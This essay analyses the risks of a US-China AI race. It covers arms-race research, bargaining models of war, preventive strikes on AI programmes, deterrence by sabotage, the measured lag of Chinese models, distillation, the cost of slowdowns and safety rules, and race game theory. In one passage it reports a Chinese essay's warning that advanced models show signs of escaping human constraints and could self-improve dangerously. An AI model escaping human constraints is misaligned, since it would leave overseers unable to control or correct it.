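Even the better studies face the problem that governments arm because they expect to fight. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 50 bitter rivalries, each with a 50 percent chance of war, and 50 mild ones, each with a 5 percent chance. Governments start arms races in 80 percent of the bitter rivalries but only 10 percent of the mild ones. Even if arms races had no effect on war, about 45 percent of the rivalries with arms races would be expected to end in war, compared with about 13 percent of those without.

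Suppose that 45 of 100 rivalries involve an arms race and about 20 of those end in war, while about seven of the other 55 do. A researcher who compared the two groups would find war in 45 percent of the rivalries with an arms race and 13 percent of those without one, and might conclude that arms races more than triple the risk of war.

Comparing only rivals reduces this error but does not remove it, because some rivals are more hostile than others. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl returned to the question in 2011 and found that arms races were associated with war mainly in the later stages of a rivalry, after relations had had time to deteriorate. At that point, an arms race could be making matters worse, or both governments could have given up on peace.

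Glaser's work suggests that asking whether a government has good reason to arm is more useful than asking whether arms races are dangerous in general. Building weapons can be a government's best choice when attack is easier than defence, when it faces a rising rival, or when a new technology makes its existing weapons obsolete, as the *Dreadnought* did to Britain's fleet. If war follows, those conditions caused it. Arming itself causes danger when a government builds more than it needs, or builds the wrong things, and frightens a rival that would have left it alone. Applying this to AI requires asking exactly what each side is building and why the other would fear it.

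The numbers from these studies do not apply directly to AI, because they concern military budgets and soldiers, while most AI investment is private and civilian. The studies do suggest that competition between two hostile nuclear powers is more worrying than competition between friendly countries, even if researchers cannot say how much the competition itself adds to the risk of war.

### Uncertainty about relative power

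James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) begins with the puzzle of why governments fight, since war is expensive and two governments that knew how a war would end could agree to the same result without fighting. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two countries dispute something worth 100, that each would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and that fighting would cost each of them 10. Each would expect to gain 40 by fighting, so both would be better off with an equal split, which would give them 50 each.

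But if each government thought its own chance of winning was 70 percent, each would expect 60 from a war, and no division of 100 gives both sides that much. So they could go to war even though neither was reckless.

AI could make this kind of mistake more common. A rival's AI is hard to measure, and a government cannot easily prove its own strength without giving some of it away. If an AI system has found a way into an enemy's air defences, for example, revealing this would let the enemy close the gap. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government might enter a confrontation unaware that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Fake videos and documents, including some from third countries, could add to the confusion.

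Such errors would be less dangerous if war were very destructive. If a war might turn nuclear and cause each side losses of 60 instead of 10, two governments that both saw a 70 percent chance of victory would each expect to gain only 10 by fighting. They would have ample room for a settlement despite misjudging their strength. AI might also improve intelligence and help governments estimate the balance of power more accurately. Uncertainty about AI is therefore more likely to cause a limited clash, in which leaders think they can control the damage, than a deliberate all-out war.

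### Fear of a sudden shift

Two governments can also fight when they agree exactly on how strong they are. In the same example, each country now has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a war costs each 10. Suppose both know that next year one of them will have AI that raises its chance to 90 percent. That country would then refuse any settlement that gave it less than 80, leaving at most 20 for the other, which could expect 40 by fighting now.

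The rising country could promise to accept an equal split forever. Both countries would gain if the other country believed this, but nothing would make the rising country keep its promise once it was strong enough to demand more. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In this simple model, a preventive war makes sense when the shift in power exceeds the two countries' combined losses from fighting. Here the shift is 40 and the losses are 20.

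Governments can adjust to a shift in power that takes 20 years, but one that takes six months may leave no time to bargain. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence. If Chinese leaders believed such a programme would succeed quickly, the recommendation itself would give them a reason to fear the shift.

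Power may shift more slowly. Fearon and Scharre both note that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production before soldiers can use it. Others expect spies to copy an AI breakthrough too soon for the advantage to last. A government that thinks it can catch up by theft has less reason to start a war.

Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding promises, which would solve the commitment problem directly. But both governments would have to trust such a system before either gained the advantage, and the country that expected to win the race would have the least reason to accept it.

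### Attacking a rival's AI programme

Governments have used force to stop others from building nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the targeted countries had nuclear weapons. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China tested its first bomb in 1964, but decided against it.

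An attack on the AI programme of the United States or China would be much harder to justify. Leaders would have to believe that the rival was close to a breakthrough, that it would use the result against them, and that an attack would delay it long enough to be worth the retaliation. They would also have to think that spying, catching up or making a deal would not work as well. If they doubted any of this, waiting would look better, because starting a war is irreversible and they could still attack later.

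Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined this danger in a 2025 working paper for RAND, an American research organisation. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper to support the sceptical view that neither country would readily go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Training an AI model looks much like other work in a data centre, whereas a plant that enriches uranium to weapons grade has few innocent explanations. An attacker would have trouble convincing allies, or even its own officials, that the danger was real.

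This scepticism is persuasive about an unprovoked attack in peacetime, but less so if a war over something else has already begun, because data centres would then be natural military targets and the attacker would have less to lose by hitting them.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

In Fearon's model, nuclear weapons make a preventive war irrational because the damage would outweigh any possible gain. A rival with superintelligence would change this only if it could take away the other country's ability to retaliate. Much of the fear of a sudden shift in power therefore depends on whether AI could make nuclear weapons useless.

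In "One does not simply dismiss the nuclear revolution", a chapter in RAND's 2025 collection on AI and international security, Fearon argues that AI could not neutralize a country's nuclear deterrent because its government could take countermeasures. A government worried about its submarines and mobile launchers could build more of them, move them more often, and deploy decoys. To defeat a missile shield, it could add warheads or use other means of delivery.

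The attacker's problem is that nearly perfect is not good enough. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and each has the same independent chance of surviving a first strike and getting past the enemy's defences:

| Chance of stopping each missile | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

Even an attacker that stopped 99 percent of the missiles would probably lose a city. It also could not test the whole system in advance. A single flaw in the defender's communications might disable every missile at once, so the missiles' chances of getting through are not independent. A defender should worry about this, but an attacker could hardly count on it.

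Some people doubt that humans can make such calculations well. Rendall and colleagues quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that superintelligence would have powers people once ascribed to gods. On this view, human strategists who ask whether it could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon asks in reply how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger isn't necessarily improbable because it is hard to imagine, and that viruses were once hard to imagine too.

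Fearon's argument covers every method that people can currently describe, and governments have to plan around those methods. But it cannot rule out unknown methods, and people who expect superintelligence expect it to find some.

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, leaders might not believe him. A government that wrongly feared a first strike could put its forces on higher alert or give local commanders more authority to fire. Rendall and colleagues warn that such fears could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. They also think decades without a nuclear war have made people too confident in deterrence, because a system with a small chance of failing each year will probably fail eventually. This objection applies with or without AI, so deterrence could survive superintelligence and still be a poor guarantee of peace.

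### Taiwan

The dispute over Taiwan is the one an AI race could most easily make worse. Because export controls keep the best Taiwanese-made chips from Chinese companies, a war that destroyed the island's factories would do more immediate harm to American AI than to Chinese AI. Chinese leaders who feared a lasting American advantage might therefore find an attack or a blockade more attractive.

Destroying the factories would be a slow way to stop an American breakthrough, though. Installed chips would keep working, and American companies have more of them. A blockade would reduce the supply of new chips over the following years, but the fear is of a sudden shift in the next few months. China could not simply capture the factories either, because they need foreign machines, spare parts and skilled engineers who might flee.

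Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before the island's chips became important, and Chinese nationalism gives China's leaders a reason to want it that has nothing to do with AI. The AI race therefore seems more likely to make a crisis over Taiwan harder to settle than to start one. An American president might refuse a compromise because it put the chip supply at risk, and a Chinese leader might take that refusal as proof that the United States wanted to keep China behind.

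New chip factories in the United States would reduce this pressure, but they could also make Americans less willing to defend Taiwan, because the island would matter less to AI. If Beijing noticed, the risk of an attack could rise.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think that fear of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the attempt, and since each government knows this, none should try.

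The sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference in a model's training. If that failed, the rival could use cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already vulnerable to such sabotage. They want governments to make the arrangement more stable by telling each other what would provoke an attack, building large data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection of AI projects.

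The proposal has an advantage over a simple race because it gives a country that is behind an option besides hurrying or starting a war, and it requires no trust. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has suggested changes that would help it meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that the proposal probably would not work.

One weakness is that the attack has to come at the right time. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but no visible event separates an ordinary AI project from a bid for superintelligence. A rival that waits for certainty may act too late, but acting on suspicion may mean attacking a harmless project and giving the other country good reason to hit back.

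The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter a secret project. Suppose a rival has a 60 percent chance of noticing the project in time and a 50 percent chance of stopping it if it does. The project then faces only a 30 percent risk of being stopped. A leader who expected lasting dominance might accept that risk, especially since the penalty would be a ruined data centre and some months of delay. Under mutual assured destruction, the penalty was far worse and much more certain. Companies could also copy their models to several sites, and their researchers would keep the knowledge they had gained.

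If sabotage became more reliable, a government might disable its rival's AI at the start of any serious crisis, before the rival could do the same. Submarines stabilised the Cold War because they could survive a first strike, whereas this proposal depends on the most valuable AI systems remaining easy to attack. A country whose army relied on those systems would be reluctant to leave them exposed.

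The nuclear analogy has also inspired a nearly opposite proposal. According to Hatz, Seth Baum and colleagues (2022) suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. The United States could not easily threaten retaliation for attacks on its own data centres while treating attacks on Chinese ones as a normal way to keep the peace.

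## How close the rival is and what slowing down would cost

A country that wants to slow down needs to know how close its rival is. Governments have often misjudged this, as the British Admiralty did in the naval scare of 1909. They have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals.

### Three earlier rivals

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be trying to build an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier, and the German army did start a uranium project. By 1942, however, the army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists carried on with small reactor experiments. The Americans did not know this and built an enormous project, largely to get the bomb first. In November 1944 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of an American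 mission to investigate the German work, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project because the German threat had gone, but almost nobody followed him. The project continued, and the United States bombed Hiroshima less than nine months after Goudsmit's discovery.

After Sputnik, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, American satellites had photographed the likely launch sites, and the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, while the United States already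 had dozens. Kennedy's government still ordered about 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles.

The Soviet Union really was racing to develop biological weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Soviet leaders then set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories that secretly developed them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some eminent American scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the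 Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old sites in 1991.

A government can therefore race against a rival that has given up, or trust one that is cheating. Three famous cases cannot show which mistake is more common. They suggest that it matters how easy the weapon is to see, since analysts can count launch pads in satellite images, but a germ warfare plant looks much like a vaccine factory. They also show that racing is not always wise, even when a rival is secretly racing. The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, because it could deter an attack with nuclear ones.

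### How far behind Chinese models are

Anyone can test an AI model once a company has released it, so outsiders can measure how far China lags more accurately than Kennedy could count Soviet missiles. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, the model with the highest score has always been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

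OpenAI's o3, for example, scored about 147 in April 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145 in September, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly less in December. By then Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. These scores are imprecise (the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from about 140 to 153), so nobody can be sure to within a few months when a Chinese model matched a particular American one.

Other evaluators get similar lags but disagree about the trend. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. But CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, put the same DeepSeek model eight months behind and thought the gap was widening, as The Decoder reports. Two government estimates for the same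 model can therefore differ by as much as the change they are meant to detect. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, a joint American and British assessment found a lag of about six months in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

The gap also fluctuates as companies release models. The Associated Press reported in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September. Forecasts based on the latest Chinese success have proved wrong. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but on Epoch's index it did not. The paper's main point, however, was that America's larger stock of chips mattered more.

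All these figures are based on models' public release dates. ChinaTalk thinks this understates the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their best models for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### Why 2.7 percent and seven months can both be right

Qi cites a gap that looks much smaller, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the best Chinese model 2.7 percent behind the best American one. Elbaum (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that this is the gap on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, and that it was 17 percent in 2023. But Stanford's previous report put it at 1.7 percent in February 2025, so it has grown slightly since then.

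Arena's ratings work like chess ratings. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, because the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. Suppose the best American model is rated 1,500 and the best Chinese one 1,460. The gap is 2.7 percent, and the rating formula predicts that users will prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points lower, the ratings would be 500 and 460 and the gap would be almost 9 percent, but users would still prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

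A percentage also leaves out how fast the leader is improving. If the leader scores 150 on an index and gains a point a month, a rival seven points behind is less than 5 percent behind, but seven months behind. The time gap is more useful for deciding how long a country can slow down. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 uses "gap" to mean the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another.

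The gap looks even smaller on easy tests. The American lead almost vanished on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but fell only from 13.5 percent to 8.1 percent on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images and text, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*.

Changes in the points gap can mislead because the trend depends on the starting date. Reading from Epoch's chart, SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Measured to that last date, China had been catching up since 2023 but falling behind since January 2025. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 was 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

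### How the Institute for Progress explains the lag

If chips decided everything, China would be further behind than it is. ChinaTalk describes how the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated the difference:

1. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. In the past, AI capabilities have risen with computing power at a fairly regular rate. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
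3. Distillation lets Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this partly on DeepSeek's experiments in training smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model.
4. Subtracting 6.5 from 13 leaves a lag of about 6.5 months, close to what evaluators measure.

A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation is therefore worth two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

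The inputs are uncertain, so the match between the calculation and the measured lag is less impressive than it looks. If ChinaTalk is right about the two months of unreleased progress, the true lag is nearer nine months, leaving distillation to explain only four of the 13 months. In its own August 2026 report, IFP uses a tenfold advantage in computing power and a current lead of about eight months. It says countering distillation could add about seven months to that lead, but this figure comes from an American industry estimate, and American AI companies want the government to act against distillation.

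The American advantage in computing power would be much larger if Chinese companies had to rely on Chinese chips. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies narrow the gap to about tenfold by obtaining American chips, legally or not, and by using intermediaries to have chips made in foreign factories. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on rented Nvidia chips in Thailand. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

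### How much distillation matters

Distillation has become more valuable because companies now train their best models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successes. This takes a lot of computing power. American companies use more than half of their computing power on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that trains its own model on the finished model's answers gets some of the benefit without having to run all the failed attempts.

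DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. This shows that the method, called distillation, works, but both models were DeepSeek's own, so it does not show how much Chinese companies' progress depends on American models. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, which is better evidence that Chinese companies find copying American models useful.

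Several writers think the effect of distillation is exaggerated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that outputs from the best models give a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges the impact of three Chinese companies' use of Anthropic's models to be very mixed, partly because much distillation is routine work, such as cleaning up data, that many other models could do. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, concedes that test scores cannot distinguish copied progress from original progress.

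Even if distillation were blocked, Chinese companies could still follow American ones by imitating them. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice tasks much more cheaply, and it already knows which methods work. In an article on how smaller laboratories keep up, Epoch AI recalls that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

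American companies are now testing how much distillation matters by trying to block it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. If distillation matters as much as IFP thinks, Chinese models should fall several months further behind. But Chinese companies can still learn from the code a model writes and the steps it takes, because customers have to see both. ChinaTalk thinks they have copied most in coding.

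Some people think the gap between American and Chinese models is already growing. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, but the index had just changed its methods. Washington was also making it harder to rent chips, so if Chinese models do fall behind, it will be hard to tell whether distillation or the chip shortage was responsible.

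### Slowing down by using less computing power

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that to judge how long the United States could slow down, officials need to know what the gap would be if American companies changed course. The present gap does not directly show that. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which depend on China's own chips, researchers and data, and ones derived from the United States through copying, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. An American slowdown would not directly affect the homegrown capabilities but would leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

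One way to slow down is to limit the computing power that companies may use to develop new models. ChinaTalk expects this to cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. IFP's figures give a rough idea of how much:

| Computing power American companies give up | Remaining advantage over Chinese companies | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if following is still worth 6.5 months |
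|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| Three-quarters | 4 times | 6.5 months | None |
| Fifteen-sixteenths | None | None | None |

American companies could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months of their lead, because each doubling of computing power produces the same small gain. The lead would not shrink immediately, because new models take time to train.

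The last column probably overstates the loss. Chinese companies cannot copy what American companies have not yet built, so copying helps them less as they get closer. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. To get ahead, Chinese companies would have to make their own progress. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, and a Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could close the gap but would make it difficult to truly surpass Claude.

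China could still overtake the United States under some assumptions. It might obtain many more chips, through smuggling or a change in American policy. Its companies might find much more efficient methods and keep them secret, though ChinaTalk doubts that companies short of chips would outdo American ones at this. Qian adds that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025 and that Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much. China's government might also combine its companies' computing power. If four companies with equal computing power merged, for example, each American company's advantage over them would fall to a quarter of what it was.

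The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did not expect China to catch up by stealing American methods and finished models. In its scenario, discussed in *Why America Wins*, China steals both but stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028.

### Giving up automated research

The result is less reassuring if the slowdown means not using AI to automate AI research. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when its AI can first double the speed of research. American companies decline to use it that way and continue at their ordinary speed. Chinese companies reach the same point seven months later and do use it. They gain a month on the Americans every month, so they catch up after another seven months, or 14 in all. If automation makes research five times faster, they catch up in less than two months, or about nine in all.

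This example assumes that Chinese companies have enough chips to benefit fully from automation, and that American companies do nothing when they see China speeding up. If American companies could start automating within weeks, they would not have to fall behind. Nobody yet knows how large the speed-up will be. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests suggested capabilities grew faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A government that limited automated research would therefore need to watch Chinese companies more closely than one that limited computing power.

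IFP's version of pacing is meant to limit the losses from slowing down. Companies whose automated research became too dangerous would move computing power and staff to safety research or to helping people use existing AI. They would lose some speed but could still profit from that computing power. AI progress might even remain faster than it is today, which makes the policy easier to accept but would give safety researchers less extra time.

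### Delaying releases

Companies could instead develop models as fast as before and hold them back longer for testing. This would not slow the growth of capabilities, but it would give Chinese companies older models to copy.

Suppose American companies are nine months ahead in their laboratories but wait two months to release each model, so they appear seven months ahead. Now suppose they wait eight months. If Chinese companies depended on nothing American, their progress would be unaffected, and the apparent lead would shrink to one month while the real lead stayed at nine. If Chinese companies depended heavily on American releases, they would slow down, and the real lead could grow towards the 13 months that IFP expects from computing power alone. With a real lead of 13 months, the apparent lead would be five.

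A release delay therefore reduces the real lead only slightly, whether or not distillation matters much. This mainly assumes that secrets don't leak. A company that withheld a powerful model for eight months would have to protect it from theft for longer, and one stolen copy could undo the delay.

The delay would also make the United States look as if it were losing. Chinese companies might top the public rankings while stronger American models were still unreleased, and politicians who judged the race by those rankings would demand an end to the policy. American companies would also lose some sales, although according to ChinaTalk the customers would not necessarily go to Chinese companies.

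Delaying releases improves safety mainly by limiting misuse by customers. It does much less to prevent loss of control inside the laboratory, because the company still builds and uses the model. IFP also worries that power could become concentrated if a company's internal models get far ahead of those available to everyone else, and longer delays would widen that gap.

### What ordinary safety rules would cost

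Most safety rules would cost far less than either kind of slowdown. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

Alexander guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training OpenAI's next major model might cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the figure to about 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for the rules that safety advocates were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits and devices that report where chips are.

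If rules cost 2 percent, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could instead train one 9.8 times as large. At 3.25 months per doubling, this would set the company back by about three days. Even if Alexander's estimate were too low and the rules cost 10 percent, the delay would be about two weeks.

These figures are guesses about a few laws, and a badly written rule could be a bigger burden if it made every release wait for an official's approval. Alexander also accepts that ten rules costing 10 percent each could tip a close race. But he compares safety rules with chip exports, which many opponents of the rules support. IFP calculated that selling China advanced chips freely could have cut the American advantage in computing power to about twofold. By the same arithmetic, a fall from 16-fold to twofold would take nearly ten months off the American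 lead.

The effects of rules on the use of AI are harder to estimate this way. Alexander worries more about laws like Colorado's, which would require schools, hospitals and small businesses to assess whether their AI discriminates. Such a law might barely affect the training of models but slow their adoption, the area where he thinks China is strongest.

### Whether China wants superintelligence first

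Chinese policy focuses mostly on using AI throughout the economy, as Chan told Congress. According to JPMorganChase, the United States expects an advantage from having the most capable models, while China expects one from wide adoption and from building AI into physical systems.

The Chinese government's approach to distillation fits this description. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents and found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheap enough for factories, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Small copies of existing models help with that but would not by themselves produce the first superintelligence.

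Alexander calls China's strategy "fast follow". On this account, China accepts being a year or two behind for about a decade while it learns to make advanced chips, and tries to win by putting slightly weaker AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. Alexander reasons that Chinese leaders would not accept this lag if they believed AI would soon improve itself into superintelligence. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because the shortage of chips could also explain the strategy.

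Some Chinese executives want to lead. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it did not close the gap between originality and imitation. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Such statements also attract staff and investors, as they do in California, and neither man controls China's policy. But AI Under Heaven reports that DeepSeek had been considering projects such as nuclear fusion and air taxis before ChatGPT led Liang to bet on language models. An American success can evidently turn a Chinese company into a competitor, and a visible success with superintelligence might do the same to the Chinese government.

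The Chinese government has begun to take more extreme possibilities seriously in its public statements. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

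The essay is evidence that some Chinese officials have thought about superintelligence, but weaker evidence of what they will do. Leaders who expect an intelligence explosion have a reason to avoid a race that could kill everyone, and also a new reason to fear that the United States will get there first. One essay doesn't establish a change of policy, and the party may use warnings about extinction to argue for more influence over international rules.

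The public evidence is more consistent with China trying to stay close behind and spread AI through its economy than with an all-out attempt to reach superintelligence first. But the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, in secret, and China could be hiding an AI project too. Such a project would be harder to hide in one respect, because it would need huge numbers of chips, which China is short of. However, a data centre training a superintelligence looks much like one serving a chatbot.

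## Whether racing leaves room for safety

A company or country that could slow down may still refuse if it expects a rival to overtake it. Researchers study this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

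### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a model that many later ones build on. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, however careful the other teams were.

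A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that gives up a little safety is slightly more likely to win, but slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. In equilibrium the two effects balance, and every team chooses

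safety = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

up to a maximum of 1. Here µ is the highest capability a team can have, so a larger µ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity makes both teams completely safe. Adding teams has the opposite effect, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins.

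If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3, which would give it slightly less than a 30 percent chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is worth slightly more on average, so it doesn't try to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, again up to 1. With an enmity of 1, the same lead would allow a safety level of only 0.3.

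In the third case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

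In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, and reducing enmity never raises it. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. For example, when µ, the importance of skill, is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

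The high percentages in the table come largely from setting µ at 1 and are not forecasts. At that value, a team can gain as much by dropping all precautions as by going from the least to the most capable. With a µ of 4, two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 67 percent to 8 percent if each team knows its own capability, and to 23 percent if everyone knows everyone's. In practice, it is therefore important to know how much speed a team gains by being careless. Scott Alexander's estimate that ordinary safety rules would delay American companies by only days suggests that µ is high for testing and reporting.

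### How beliefs about risk change the game

A simpler example shows when racing makes sense. Two countries each choose to race or slow down. Each country values winning at 1, a rival's win at 0.6 and a disaster at 0. If there is no disaster, each country wins half the time when both make the same choice, and a country that races alone always wins. The risk of disaster is 5 percent if both slow down, 15 percent if one races and 20 percent if both race. These figures are illustrative.

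If both slow down, each can expect an average of 0.8 when there is no disaster. The chance of no disaster is 95 percent, so the result is 0.76. The other results are calculated the same way. The right-hand columns raise the risk of disaster to 45 percent if one side races and 50 percent if both do.

| A country's choice | Lower risk: rival slows | Lower risk: rival races | Higher risk: rival slows | Higher risk: rival races |
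|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Race | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

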